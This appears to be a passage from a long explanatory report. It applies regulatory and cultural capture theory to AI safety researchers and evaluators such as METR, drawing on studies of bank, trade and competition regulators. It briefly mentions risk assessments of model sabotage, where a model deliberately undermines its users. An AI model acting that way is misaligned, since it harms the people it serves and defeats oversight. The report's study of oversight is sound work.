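# Cultural capture and AI safety researchers' ties to AI developers

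## What regulatory capture means, and why it is applied to safety researchers

Regulatory capture occurs when the people who oversee an industry come to serve that industry instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain how American agencies that supervised railways, airlines and banks behaved. In its best-known form, the industry gains influence through material rewards, such as campaign contributions, bribes or the prospect of a well-paid job. In cultural capture, overseers adopt the industry's outlook because they move in the same social circles, admire the same people and see themselves as part of the same group. Some critics now apply the idea to AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from AI. Many of these researchers work for developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind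 and Meta. Many of the others have friends or former colleagues there.

Suppose a researcher has several friends at an AI developer. She reviews the evidence for the company's claim that its new model is safe, and she agrees with the claim. An outsider who knows all this can't conclude much from her agreement, because she would agree either if the claim were true and she had judged it well, or if years of dinners with the people who wrote it had made their assumptions feel like common sense.

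In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report explaining how dangerous it thought its models were and why it considered the risk acceptable. One section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that section and accepted the conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Whether readers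 already suspect capture will affect whether they notice METR's agreement with Anthropic or its criticism.

### Stigler's theory

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which attacked the assumption that regulation exists to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can coerce people, which no firm can lawfully do, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products, and fix prices. Stigler thought that firms usually prefer barriers to cash, because new firms would enter the industry to share the cash. American oil refiners, for example, preferred a quota on imported oil to direct payments because they did not have to share the quota with new refiners.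 The quota cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in direct payments would have benefited the industry just as much.

A democracy can put up with this because it costs each person so little. Spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time, $5 billion comes to about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners have good reason to study it closely, hire lobbyists and pay for campaigns. ProMarket (2021), an economics magazine, traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

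Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains. Nationally, limits tended to be tighter in states with short railway hauls, where trucks threatened railways more, and looser in states with many farm trucks. Stigler attributed this pattern to the railway and farm lobbies. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that thinly populated states would have had both longer railway hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so legislators who cared only about safety might have set similar limits. An outsider judging a safety researcher with friends in the industry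 faces the same problem, because a result that suits the industry could come from either capture or sound judgement.

In Stigler's account, capture doesn't require anyone to hold a mistaken belief. Politicians and commissioners respond to votes and money, and he thought it useless to preach to them. An older remark comes closer to describing cultural capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Later scholars repeatedly cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014) reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it is evidence only of what one interested party predicted, not of what the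 commission went on to do.

### Carpenter and Moss's definition

Carpenter and his co-editor, the historian David Moss, thought people diagnose capture far too readily. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, critics widely alleged capture, seldom with thorough evidence. Baxter, in *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, compares the charge to a losing boxer's complaint that he was robbed, which he will make whether or not the judges scored the fight correctly.

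On Carpenter and Moss's definition, capture occurs when regulation, as written or as applied, repeatedly turns from the public interest towards the interests of the industry, and the industry both intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. What the public interest was in the case at hand, stated precisely enough that somebody could prove the statement wrong.
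2. That policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. That the industry meant this to happen, and did something effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Evidence that the industry benefited or had a motive does not meet the third demand. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. They regard the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, as the closest thing to a proven example, but even there they find industry intent hard to prove.

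The first demand is also hard to meet. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, looks at the American bank regulators who loosened rules in the two decades before the crash. Their decisions look disastrous in hindsight, but defenders had plausible arguments then that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome alone does not prove that a decision was bad at the time. For the worst outcomes from AI, critics don't even have hindsight, because the disputed catastrophes have not happened. So if a reviewer calls a risk "very low", critics can't easily say what she should have called it.

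Capture can be weak or strong. In weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be with no regulation. In strong capture, the influence does so much damage that the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. A safety reviewer who softens her findings but still catches serious errors would be weakly captured. Capture would be strong if her approval gave people false confidence in a dangerous model, so that they would be safer with no review. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the AI safety community, comes close to alleging strong capture. It argues that outside testing of models, the community's flagship project, ended up helping the AI companies.

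The firms Stigler described mostly wanted more regulation, to keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. Critics of safety researchers make both kinds of complaint. Some think the researchers are too lenient with developers, which would be corrosive capture. Others think they promote rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow, which is much closer to what Stigler described.

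### Who the safety researchers are

The people in this debate fall into five groups. All of them examine or influence what developers do, but very few can block it.

Safety staff inside the developers have the most direct access to the evidence. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, for example, reviews the company's risk reports. When METR (2025) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people who use it, the company gave METR an unredacted draft of the team's internal review. For a later model, METR (2026) again received a draft of the team's review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Such staff can object or resign, but their employer decides whether to release the model.

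External evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, are organisations outside the developers that test models or check safety claims. METR is funded by donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers, but it relies on extensive free access to the developers' models. It has had little formal power. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be described as an audit. METR did the work under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal agreement that its findings would affect a release.

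The terms have since improved. Some earlier agreements let companies approve the published text, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no such right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR still warns that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability. It also tells staff to comment on developers using only public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), so an evaluator who says nothing about a company may be keeping a promise of confidentiality.

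Evaluating AI developers involves some closeness to them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to compete with developers to hire the people it needs. Baxter, a law professor and former bank executive, says that bank supervisors similarly need expertise and constant contact with banks, so some degree of influence is inevitable and may even be useful. The friendship in the opening example is therefore weak evidence of capture, since a reviewer with no friends at any developer might also never have learned how developers work.

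Grantmakers decide which outside researchers get the money to stay independent of AI developers. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and much of the field's money comes from effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. A grantmaker can fund a critic for years but has no authority to inspect a model. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* applies the idea of capture to this group. It predicts that donations from Anthropic's employees, who share friends, information and a financial interest in the company, will shape which work gets funded. It calls this prediction testable and acknowledges that some employees may fund the company's critics.

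Independent researchers, who work in universities, in small nonprofits or alone, can publish without a developer's permission, but they usually have to work from public models and documents. Their independence is also relative. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies.

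The remaining group is government AI institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and helps to fund METR, but it cannot block a release. The European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on how humans might lose control of AI systems. Unlike the UK institute, it is a regulator in the ordinary sense, because it helps to enforce the European Union's AI Act.

### The objection that they are not regulators

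Safety researchers outside the government institutes hold no public office, so "capture" can look like the wrong word for them. A statute defines whom a railway commissioner must serve, and he violates it if he serves the railways instead. METR's reviewers have no such statute, and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind openly works for the company. Carpenter and Moss write about regulation "in law or application", which does not cover a nonprofit's review.

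The objection seems correct as a point of law, but it is much weaker as an account of how officials make decisions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a gap between what firms and regulators know, and concentrated resources. It treats AI as a prime example. Officials in that position have to rely on people who understand the models, as do journalists and the public. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) describes scientific expertise as an increasingly central source of evidence for regulators and warns that it can be a route to capture. METR says it publishes its work so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the AI safety community turns its members' shared moral claims into technical proposals and policy recommendations.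 If the experts' judgement favours the developers, an honest official who follows it will favour them too, even without being lobbied.

There are precedents for stretching the idea this far. Carpenter and Moss's volume has a chapter by the economist Luigi Zingales on the capture of academics. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* quotes, defines capture broadly to include special interests' influence on any form of state intervention.

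The definition still has to change before it fits safety researchers. "Regulation" has to become "oversight", meaning any scrutiny that other people rely on to judge whether a developer is acting safely. A declared purpose also has to replace the legal mandate. METR, for example, calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its highest priority, and critics can hold it to that. The definition is harder to apply to safety staff inside developers, because it fits when they tell the public that their company's models are safe but fits poorly when they give their employer private advice.

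The last and contentious change concerns intent. People do not usually befriend a colleague in order to corrupt her. Carpenter and Moss count a shift in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it. Kwak argues that well-meaning overseers can absorb an industry's view by routes other than argument and evidence, and that the practical result is equivalent to capture. Only Kwak's looser version can cover a researcher whose friends never tried to influence her. But without the intent requirement, a critic needs another way to tell capture from ordinary agreement. The obvious candidate is proof that the tie changed the researcher's judgement, so that with the same evidence and different friends she would have reached a different conclusion.

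In this report, capture means a process by which oversight repeatedly shifts away from the public interest and towards the interests of the industry being overseen. Capture is material if money, jobs or funding cause the shift, and cultural if group identity, status or personal relationships do. If researchers and developers agree because they have seen the same evidence, started from the same beliefs or persuaded one another, that is convergence rather than capture.

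There are four competing views of the ties between safety researchers and developers. One is that friendship, status and a shared identity have drawn the researchers towards the developers' outlook, largely without their noticing. A more traditional view is that salaries, shares, grants and career prospects are enough to explain the same behaviour. Defenders of the researchers answer that when the two sides agree, they do so for good reasons. Some critics worry less about the researchers' own judgement than about developers using the researchers' credibility to capture government.

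## How cultural capture works: identity, status and relationships

The theory of cultural capture comes mainly from Kwak, a law professor who asked why American regulators sided with the banks so often before the crash. In one of his cases, a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank in 1992, claiming that the late fees on her credit card broke California law. During the lawsuit, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. The rule would help Citibank because a national bank's interest charges had to comply only with the law of the state where it ran its card business, and Citibank had picked South Dakota for its favourable rules. Twenty-five states and several consumer groups supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

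An official at that agency might have backed Citibank because she hoped to work for a bank one day, or because she concluded from the arguments that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper. Both explanations assume that she knew what she wanted and chose the best way to get it. Kwak adds that she might have been swayed by who was making the argument. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when the person arguing for it belongs to a group they identify with, has higher status than they do, or moves in their social circle.

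A bank lawyer could influence an official through identity, status and relationships at once if the two went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. Kwak still treats the three as separate mechanisms because each can work alone. An official who thinks of herself as a civil servant and distrusts bank lawyers may still find it awkward to oppose one she sees at her children's school. Kwak calls the process "cultural" because it works through understandings that people share but rarely state.

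### Identity

Psychologists have long known that people favour their own group even when the grouping is arbitrary. In a "minimal group" experiment, the researcher sorts strangers by something trivial, such as which of two painters they prefer, and then lets them divide money or punish each other. In one such study that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less.

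Friendship is a much stronger tie than a shared taste in paintings, but it is hard to study. People tend to befriend those who already resemble them, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the friendship changed anything. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, avoided this problem by studying the Swiss Army, which randomly assigns new officers to platoons for a four-week course. The officers spend their working days with their platoon, and by the third week they were also choosing to spend most of their limited free time with it.

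In that third week the researchers paired up 116 officers and gave each of them 20 points, worth real money. Each officer could keep his points or pass them all to his partner, in which case the researchers doubled them. If both passed, each ended up with 40. But an officer did better by keeping his points, whatever his partner did, and could finish with 60 if his partner passed. The officers knew only which platoon their partner came from, and they learned the result at home after the platoons had broken up, so nobody could earn a reputation or a favour. Even so, 69 per cent passed their points when their partner was from their own platoon, compared with 50 per cent when he was from another.

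Differences in trust accounted for most of this gap. Officers expected 57 per cent of their platoon mates to pass their points, but 41 per cent of outsiders. Once Goette and colleagues took those expectations into account, platoon membership made little further difference. They couldn't tell whether belonging to a platoon had made the officers think better of one another, or whether the officers had noticed that people treat their own group well.

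A second experiment let other officers spend points to penalise the players. They penalised a platoon mate who kept his points as heavily as an outsider who did the same, which suggests that friendship did not make them lenient. They did punish more severely when the victim came from their own platoon. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012), in *The Impact of Social Ties on Group Interactions*, compared these results with those of 230 officers whom they had grouped only by the last digit of their social security number. Those officers did go easier on members of their own group. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that groups with real friendships behave like groups that share only a label.

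If these results carry over to a safety reviewer with friends at an AI developer, the main danger is that she will believe an assurance she can't check. She may be no more likely than a stranger to excuse a fault she has seen for herself, though she might react more sharply to someone who treats her friends unfairly. This is very uncertain, because the officers were dividing points and were not asked to judge whether a technical claim was true, so the step from generosity to judgement is Kwak's inference.

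#### Akerlof and Kranton's identity utility

The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton offer a reason why belonging to a group would affect what people do even when nobody rewards them for it. Economists use "utility" for whatever makes a person better off in her own judgment, and they usually mean money or goods. Akerlof and Kranton add identity to these sources of utility. In Kwak's summary, a person's utility also depends on her group's social status, how closely she resembles its ideal member, and how well her own and other people's actions fit what she expects of the group. For example, employees who think of themselves as company insiders work harder than their pay alone would explain.

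A regulator's view of her job affects which arguments persuade her. One official may see herself as an economically sophisticated steward of efficient markets, and another as a defender of ordinary people against large corporations. Both want ordinary people to be better off, but the steward will be more open to the argument that late fees lower the overall cost of credit, because accepting it fits how she sees herself.

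As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a safety reviewer must endorse or reject a developer's claim that its new model is safe. Her tests count against the claim, and she thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being true. She has no shares in the company, no grant from it and no wish to work there. A right answer is worth 10 units to her and a wrong one is worth nothing. Endorsing the claim therefore has an expected value of 4 and rejecting it has an expected value of 6, so she should reject it if she considers only accuracy.

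Now suppose she and her friends at the company pride themselves on being level-headed and not raising false alarms. Endorsing the claim lets her be that kind of person, which is worth another 3 units.

| Her estimate that the claim is true | Value of endorsing | Value of rejecting | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 | Endorse |
| 40% | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | Endorse |
| 30% | 3 + 3 = 6 | 7 | Reject |

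At 40 per cent she endorses a claim that she thinks is probably false, with no money at stake. The identity bonus lowers her threshold for endorsing a claim from 50 to 35 per cent, so it changes her decision only on claims between those two figures. She still follows strong evidence, and someone who checked her record on clear-cut cases would find nothing wrong with it. The range shrinks if she cares more about accuracy. If a right answer were worth 20 units to her, the bonus would matter only between 42.5 and 50 per cent.

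The same bonus could make a reviewer too harsh. If her friends took pride in catching companies out, she would get the 3 units for rejecting the claim, and she would reject some claims she thought were probably true. Identity helps an industry only when the overseer identifies with it. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency often join because they want to protect the environment, and critics sometimes accuse the agency of being captured by environmental groups.

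Kwak gives two reasons why bank regulators tended to identify with banks. First, people moved constantly between regulators and banks. From 2009 to mid-2010 alone, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. He describes regulators and bankers as "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". Second, until Congress created a consumer bureau in 2010, no federal agency's main job was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. That year, when staff setting up the new bureau visited a large financial institution, one of its executives mistook an employee of the bank regulator for a member of their team and introduced himself. The regulator's employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

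### Status

The economists Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel tested whether people treat others better merely because they have higher status. They gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars". The participants thought the stars had earned their title, but the researchers had in effect chosen them at random. Everyone then played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Players offered the stars more than everyone else.

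Kwak considers the innocent explanation that the players thought people who do well in quizzes deserve more money or are more likely to turn down a low offer. He replies that success in one area would still be affecting how people behave in an unrelated one. Albrecht et al. (2013) note that, in other experiments, people also punish high-status participants less for antisocial behaviour.

Oversight depends more on whose opinions people adopt than on whom they treat generously. In an experiment on charitable giving, low-status participants were more likely to copy high-status donors than the other way round. Anthropologists describe a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although skill at catching turtles is no sign of political judgement. High-status people have the most influence when others find it hard to work out the answer themselves, as an official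 without advanced mathematics would when judging a bank's risk model.

People may copy those of higher status out of deference, or to gain some of that status themselves. Kwak thinks copying opinions can confer status as well as copying possessions can. For example, a regulator who can't afford a banker's house can still adopt a banker's views about derivatives.

Finance was prestigious in the years before the crash. At one point it attracted 40 per cent of the Princeton students who took a job straight after graduating. It also had the support of famous economists, including several Nobel prizewinners. Kwak describes regulators deciding how much capital banks should hold against losses. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. Eminent economists recommended replacing them with statistical models that nobody had properly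 tested in practice and that some regulators might not have understood.

A regulator who chose the models may have been acting rationally because, as Kwak accepts, support from many leading economists is some evidence that a theory is right. In the quiz experiment, the researchers could separate status from expertise because they assigned the status themselves. In banking, the most prestigious people were often also the best informed, and nobody has a comparable way to work out how much of a regulator's deference was due to status and how much to expertise.

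### Relationships

In November 2009 the US Treasury invited finance bloggers to meet senior officials. One of them, Steve Randy Waldman, wrote afterwards that he had come away flattered, grateful and more sympathetic to the people he had met. "In other words, I have been corrupted, a little," he concluded. Kwak, who went to a similar meeting a few months later, points out that cookies were the only material benefit and that the Treasury didn't pay anyone's expenses.

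People care what others think of them, especially those they see often. A study of supermarket cashiers found that how fast a cashier worked depended on the productivity of the colleagues immediately behind her, who could watch her. The effect disappeared when their shifts hardly overlapped. Kwak infers that she cared about the opinion of people who could see her, but only if she expected to keep meeting them. Laboratory games also suggest that being seen matters, since players cooperate less when their partners can't observe what they do.

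A safety reviewer who signs a report about her friends' work is in much the same position as the cashier. Her friends will read it, and she will see them again. An anonymous reviewer, or one who never expects to meet the company's staff, should feel less pressure. Pressure from colleagues could also improve a review if the people the reviewer wants to impress admire tough and careful criticism.

Friendships, then, could help consumer groups as much as banks. Kwak thinks they helped banks more because regulators already knew more people there. He mentions a similar pattern among federal oil platform inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. According to one employee of their agency, almost all of them had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and some had lifelong friends there.

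Companies can also afford to meet regulators often. Early in 2011 the chairman of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90 per cent of 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations. In Kwak's view, this gives the small, well-organised groups in Stigler's theory a further advantage, because officials get to know their lobbyists. Consumer groups could attract attention while Congress was debating a new law, but they couldn't match the industry's attendance during the months of detailed rule-making that followed, when these relationships formed.

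### How cultural and material motives combine

Bank regulators had many reasons besides cultural capture to trust markets before the crash. Academic finance seemed to support deregulation, conservative think tanks promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already believed in it. Kwak claims only that cultural capture "is likely to have lent a helping hand", and he concedes that its role in a particular decision usually can't be proved. People have always had friends and admired success, so these habits alone can't explain why regulators became more lenient when they did. Kwak argues that the habits affected regulators more as finance became harder to understand and the gap between bankers' pay and officials' salaries widened.

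Culture can also make it easier for people to serve their own material interests. Psychologists use the term "cognitive dissonance" for the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people often relieve by changing the beliefs. For example, a regulator might think her job is to protect ordinary people and believe that banks harm them, but also want to work for a bank later. She would then feel uncomfortable whenever she sided with the industry. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can help both the banks and her own career with a clear conscience. She may pick up that belief from her friends and the people she admires. According to Kwak, most regulators probably don't see themselves as trading favours for personal gain.

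The reviewer in the invented example would feel a similar discomfort. She has endorsed a claim that she thinks is only 40 per cent likely to be true. She could withdraw her endorsement, but it is easier to decide that her tests were unreliable and raise her estimate to 60 per cent. From then on she is sincere, so asking her whether she believes what she wrote will reveal nothing. If she later applies for a job at the company, a critic may attribute her view to the job, although her friendships had already changed her mind. Many real cases probably involve both motives, and evidence of one won't rule out the other.

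Kwak also argues that beliefs absorbed in this way are harder to change than positions people are paid to take. An official who sides with a bank for money will switch sides if someone offers her more, but a better offer won't sway someone who has adopted a view partly because impressive people hold it. She doesn't know where the view came from, and an argument about the public interest may not change her mind either. Cultural capture is therefore less reliable for an industry than bribery, but it may last longer.

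This is plausible, but Kwak argues for it without citing any experiment that compares the two kinds of belief. Stubbornness is also a poor test for capture, because someone who has reached a correct view by studying the evidence will also refuse money to abandon it, and may be just as impatient with people who say she is wrong.

### Studies of overseers at work

Most of Kwak's evidence comes from students, soldiers and shop workers. Researchers have since studied whether the same things happen to people whose job is oversight. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviewed 39 studies and found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, which suggests that researchers had not always been studying the same thing. The review reduced these to five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks.

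The review's headings on identities and networks roughly match two of Kwak's mechanisms, but it has no separate heading for status. It defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and actions, align them with the people they regulate, and marginalise other viewpoints. The last part is useful because two regulators may agree with an industry equally often, while one regularly reads and answers its critics and the other no longer takes them seriously.

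Kwak gives an example of what this can look like. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that freeing up finance had made the world's financial system less stable. The Fed's vice-chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed didn't change its policy. But the Fed did let Rajan make his case at its own conference, and people can reject a warning because they honestly think it is wrong.

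To make such judgements less dependent on hindsight, Chesterfield and colleagues propose 33 behavioural indicators that researchers could use to study the five concepts. These should help an investigator describe how overseers act, but to call an overseer biased, somebody still has to say what an unbiased one would have believed.

#### The Dutch survey

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tested part of the theory among people who supervise Dutch financial firms. About half of these supervisors had come from the industry. Both researchers worked at the Dutch central bank. They sent an anonymous survey to all supervision staff there and at the country's financial markets authority, and analysed 254 responses.

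The survey measured supervisors' identification with the financial sector by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". The average was 3.2 on a scale from one to seven. Answers to similar questions about professional identity, such as whether being a supervisor was an important part of who they were, averaged 4.5. The anonymous answers couldn't be linked to real performance reviews, so supervisors rated their own work as they thought their boss would. Those ratings averaged 6.1 out of seven.

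Supervisors who had spent longer in the financial sector identified with it somewhat more. Veltrop and de Haan also found that supervisors who identified more with the sector rated their own performance lower, after controlling for professional identity and other differences. Identification one standard deviation higher was associated with a self-rating 0.17 standard deviations lower, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

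Professional identity appeared to protect against this. The coefficients imply an effect of roughly −0.37 among supervisors whose professional identity was one standard deviation weaker than average, and about −0.03 among those whose identity was one standard deviation stronger. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend building up supervisors' pride in their profession, which they consider more practical than keeping them away from bankers. If the result holds for safety researchers, a reviewer could have close friends at a developer and still judge its work well, provided that she thinks of herself first as a reviewer.

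The survey is weaker evidence of capture than its title suggests. In the raw data, supervisors' identification with the financial sector was barely correlated with their performance (−0.05, which could easily be chance). The harmful effect appears only when the researchers compare supervisors with similar professional identities. A reasonable explanation is that supervisors who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better ratings and could hide the harm. But the finding then depends on the researchers choosing the right statistical model.

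A more serious problem is that Veltrop and de Haan did not measure leniency towards banks. They asked about general competence, such as whether a person adequately completes her assigned duties. A supervisor who had completely absorbed the banks' outlook might think she was doing an excellent job. If her boss had absorbed it too, he would agree, and she would score well on the survey.

A single survey also couldn't follow anyone's views over time. People who like the financial sector may be more likely to work in it, which would be selection. There is one small hint of change on the job, because supervisors with more years at the agency identified slightly more with the industry (a coefficient of 0.14). Veltrop and de Haan nevertheless conclude that years of supervising made no difference, and stress that the attachment doesn't weaken over time. They also cite research on decisions at the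 US Federal Communications Commission between 1955 and 1974, where commissioners from the industry supported its interests more throughout their time in office. That is better evidence of behaviour, but it doesn't show whether identity, earlier beliefs or hopes of another job caused it.

Officials who enforce competition law seem to face similar pressures. Broulik (2022), in *Cultural Capture of Competition Policy*, looked for Kwak's three mechanisms in the United States and the European Union. Many officials appeared to see themselves as part of a community dominated by private practitioners, think highly of those practitioners and know them personally, especially in the United States. He concludes that competition policy is at risk of favouring big business, not that it has already done so.

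### Li's account of shared meanings

Kwak explains why an official might believe one side over another. The sociologist Wendy Li focuses more on how an industry can shape the question they are arguing about. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2023), she studied American digital trade policy, which includes whether governments may restrict the movement of data across borders. Li had worked in the US trade representative's office from 2015 to 2017. For the study, she interviewed 33 trade professionals, spent six months on fieldwork in Washington and obtained emails between officials and lobbyists.

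Dayen (2023), a journalist who interviewed her about the study, recounts how the policy changed. About a decade earlier, trade officials had mostly treated the internet as a copyright problem and wanted platforms held responsible for what their users posted. Technology lobbyists persuaded them to think of data like any other traded good or service, so that a rule restricting its movement looked like a tariff. Once officials accepted that comparison, a privacy law could count as a trade barrier, and removing it became part of their job.

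Friendships between lobbyists and officials helped spread the new way of thinking. One lobbyist told Li that half of a lunch with an official might be about their children and the other half about work. But the ideas also reached people who had not attended such lunches. A government research body began to study the value of digital trade, using a good deal of data from the technology companies, and raised its estimate of how much such trade would add to economic growth. Industry groups then cited the estimate to the negotiators. Li argues that this kind of capture looks like consensus because officials no longer see the alternatives.

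In The Hill's *Has Big Tech ‘captured’ US trade policy?*, Li reports that the trade office's defenders say its job is to represent American business abroad, and that without these agreements American companies would face discrimination in other countries. Li answers that lobbyists had helped to shape what officials understood the public interest to be. Her best evidence is that, in the emails and public remarks she collected, lobbyists introduced talking points that officials later repeated. This makes it likely that the lobbyists influenced the officials, although officials whom they had persuaded with good arguments would have repeated the points too.

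## The view that safety researchers are culturally captured

Some of the harshest critics of safety researchers' ties to AI developers used to belong to the same circle as the researchers. Holly Elmore was once part of the effective altruism movement and now runs PauseAI US, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most capable AI. In a June 2025 post in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (2022), her thread of short posts, she told effective altruists that they had a "serious courage problem".

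Elmore said she objected to "the fear I see in people's eyes when considering going against AI companies", not to their having a different plan for making AI safe. She thought they feared losing their "legitimacy" if the companies stopped associating with them, and losing face with an inner circle. In her view, many of them cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world, and they had agreed among themselves to see their industry ties as a good thing. Her complaint involves status, relationships and identity, although she doesn't use Kwak's terms.

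Gabriel Alfour devised the lobbying campaign of ControlAI, a group that warns politicians about extinction from AI. Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) describes the result of cultural capture as a series of convenient options for people who worry about extinction. An investor can put money into Anthropic. A programmer can join a developer's safety department or, to avoid conflicts of interest, an external evaluator. A policy specialist can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction, and a philanthropist can fund any of these. Each choice is defensible, but none involves telling the public plainly about the danger. Alfour thinks the community favours such projects partly because they "avoid alienating friends in a community that is intertwined with AI companies".

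### Kwak's five conditions

Anyone could say such things about a close-knit group they had fallen out with. Kwak gives critics something firmer to work with, because he lists the circumstances in which he expects cultural capture to matter most:

- The overseers and the industry's representatives are very similar people.
- The industry has a notable social purpose that overseers can identify with.
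- It has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
- The two sides have many social connections.
- The issues are technically complex, and nobody can easily tell who would benefit from each option.

He adds that an industry relies more on culture when laws or public scrutiny make bribes and similar rewards difficult. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so by this reasoning any influence developers have over it is more likely to be social.

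Safety researchers and developers' staff often share an intellectual background. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Many leading researchers say his writings helped them decide to join the field. Yudkowsky is also a central figure among the rationalists, a loose movement devoted to clearer reasoning. Its main forum, LessWrong, became a gathering place for safety researchers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early member of that community and gave talks about the risks of advanced AI, according to *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021.

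Effective altruism is another shared background. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from developers, and METR has also hired people from the movement's funding and recruiting organisations. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists online forums and career programmes among the ways the community spreads its ideas. The community also has some control over who belongs. Even researchers with jobs in the field must earn the trust of existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong.

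Bankers and their regulators shared a confidence in markets, whereas many safety researchers and developers' staff share a fear of what AI might do. That shared fear could make the researchers stricter, but it could also make them too trusting, because someone who has worried about AI with a friend for ten years will find it easy to believe him when he says his employer takes the danger seriously. In the Swiss Army experiments, too, officers mainly differed in how far they trusted their platoon mates.

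Developers also fit the condition about social purpose, perhaps better than banks did. A bank had to persuade regulators that its profits served the public, but an AI developer can tell a safety researcher that it exists to do what she already wants to do. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, described developers to job seekers in ways that made them look more careful than they had been. One description introduced Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company". Transformer describes a similar pattern among company leaders, who warn that AI could be catastrophic and then argue that responsible people like themselves must therefore build it first.

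Some of those leaders are probably sincere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was neglecting safety research. Kwak's point still holds, since a researcher may find a company's sincere sense of mission more persuasive than an advertising slogan.

### Prestige and access to models

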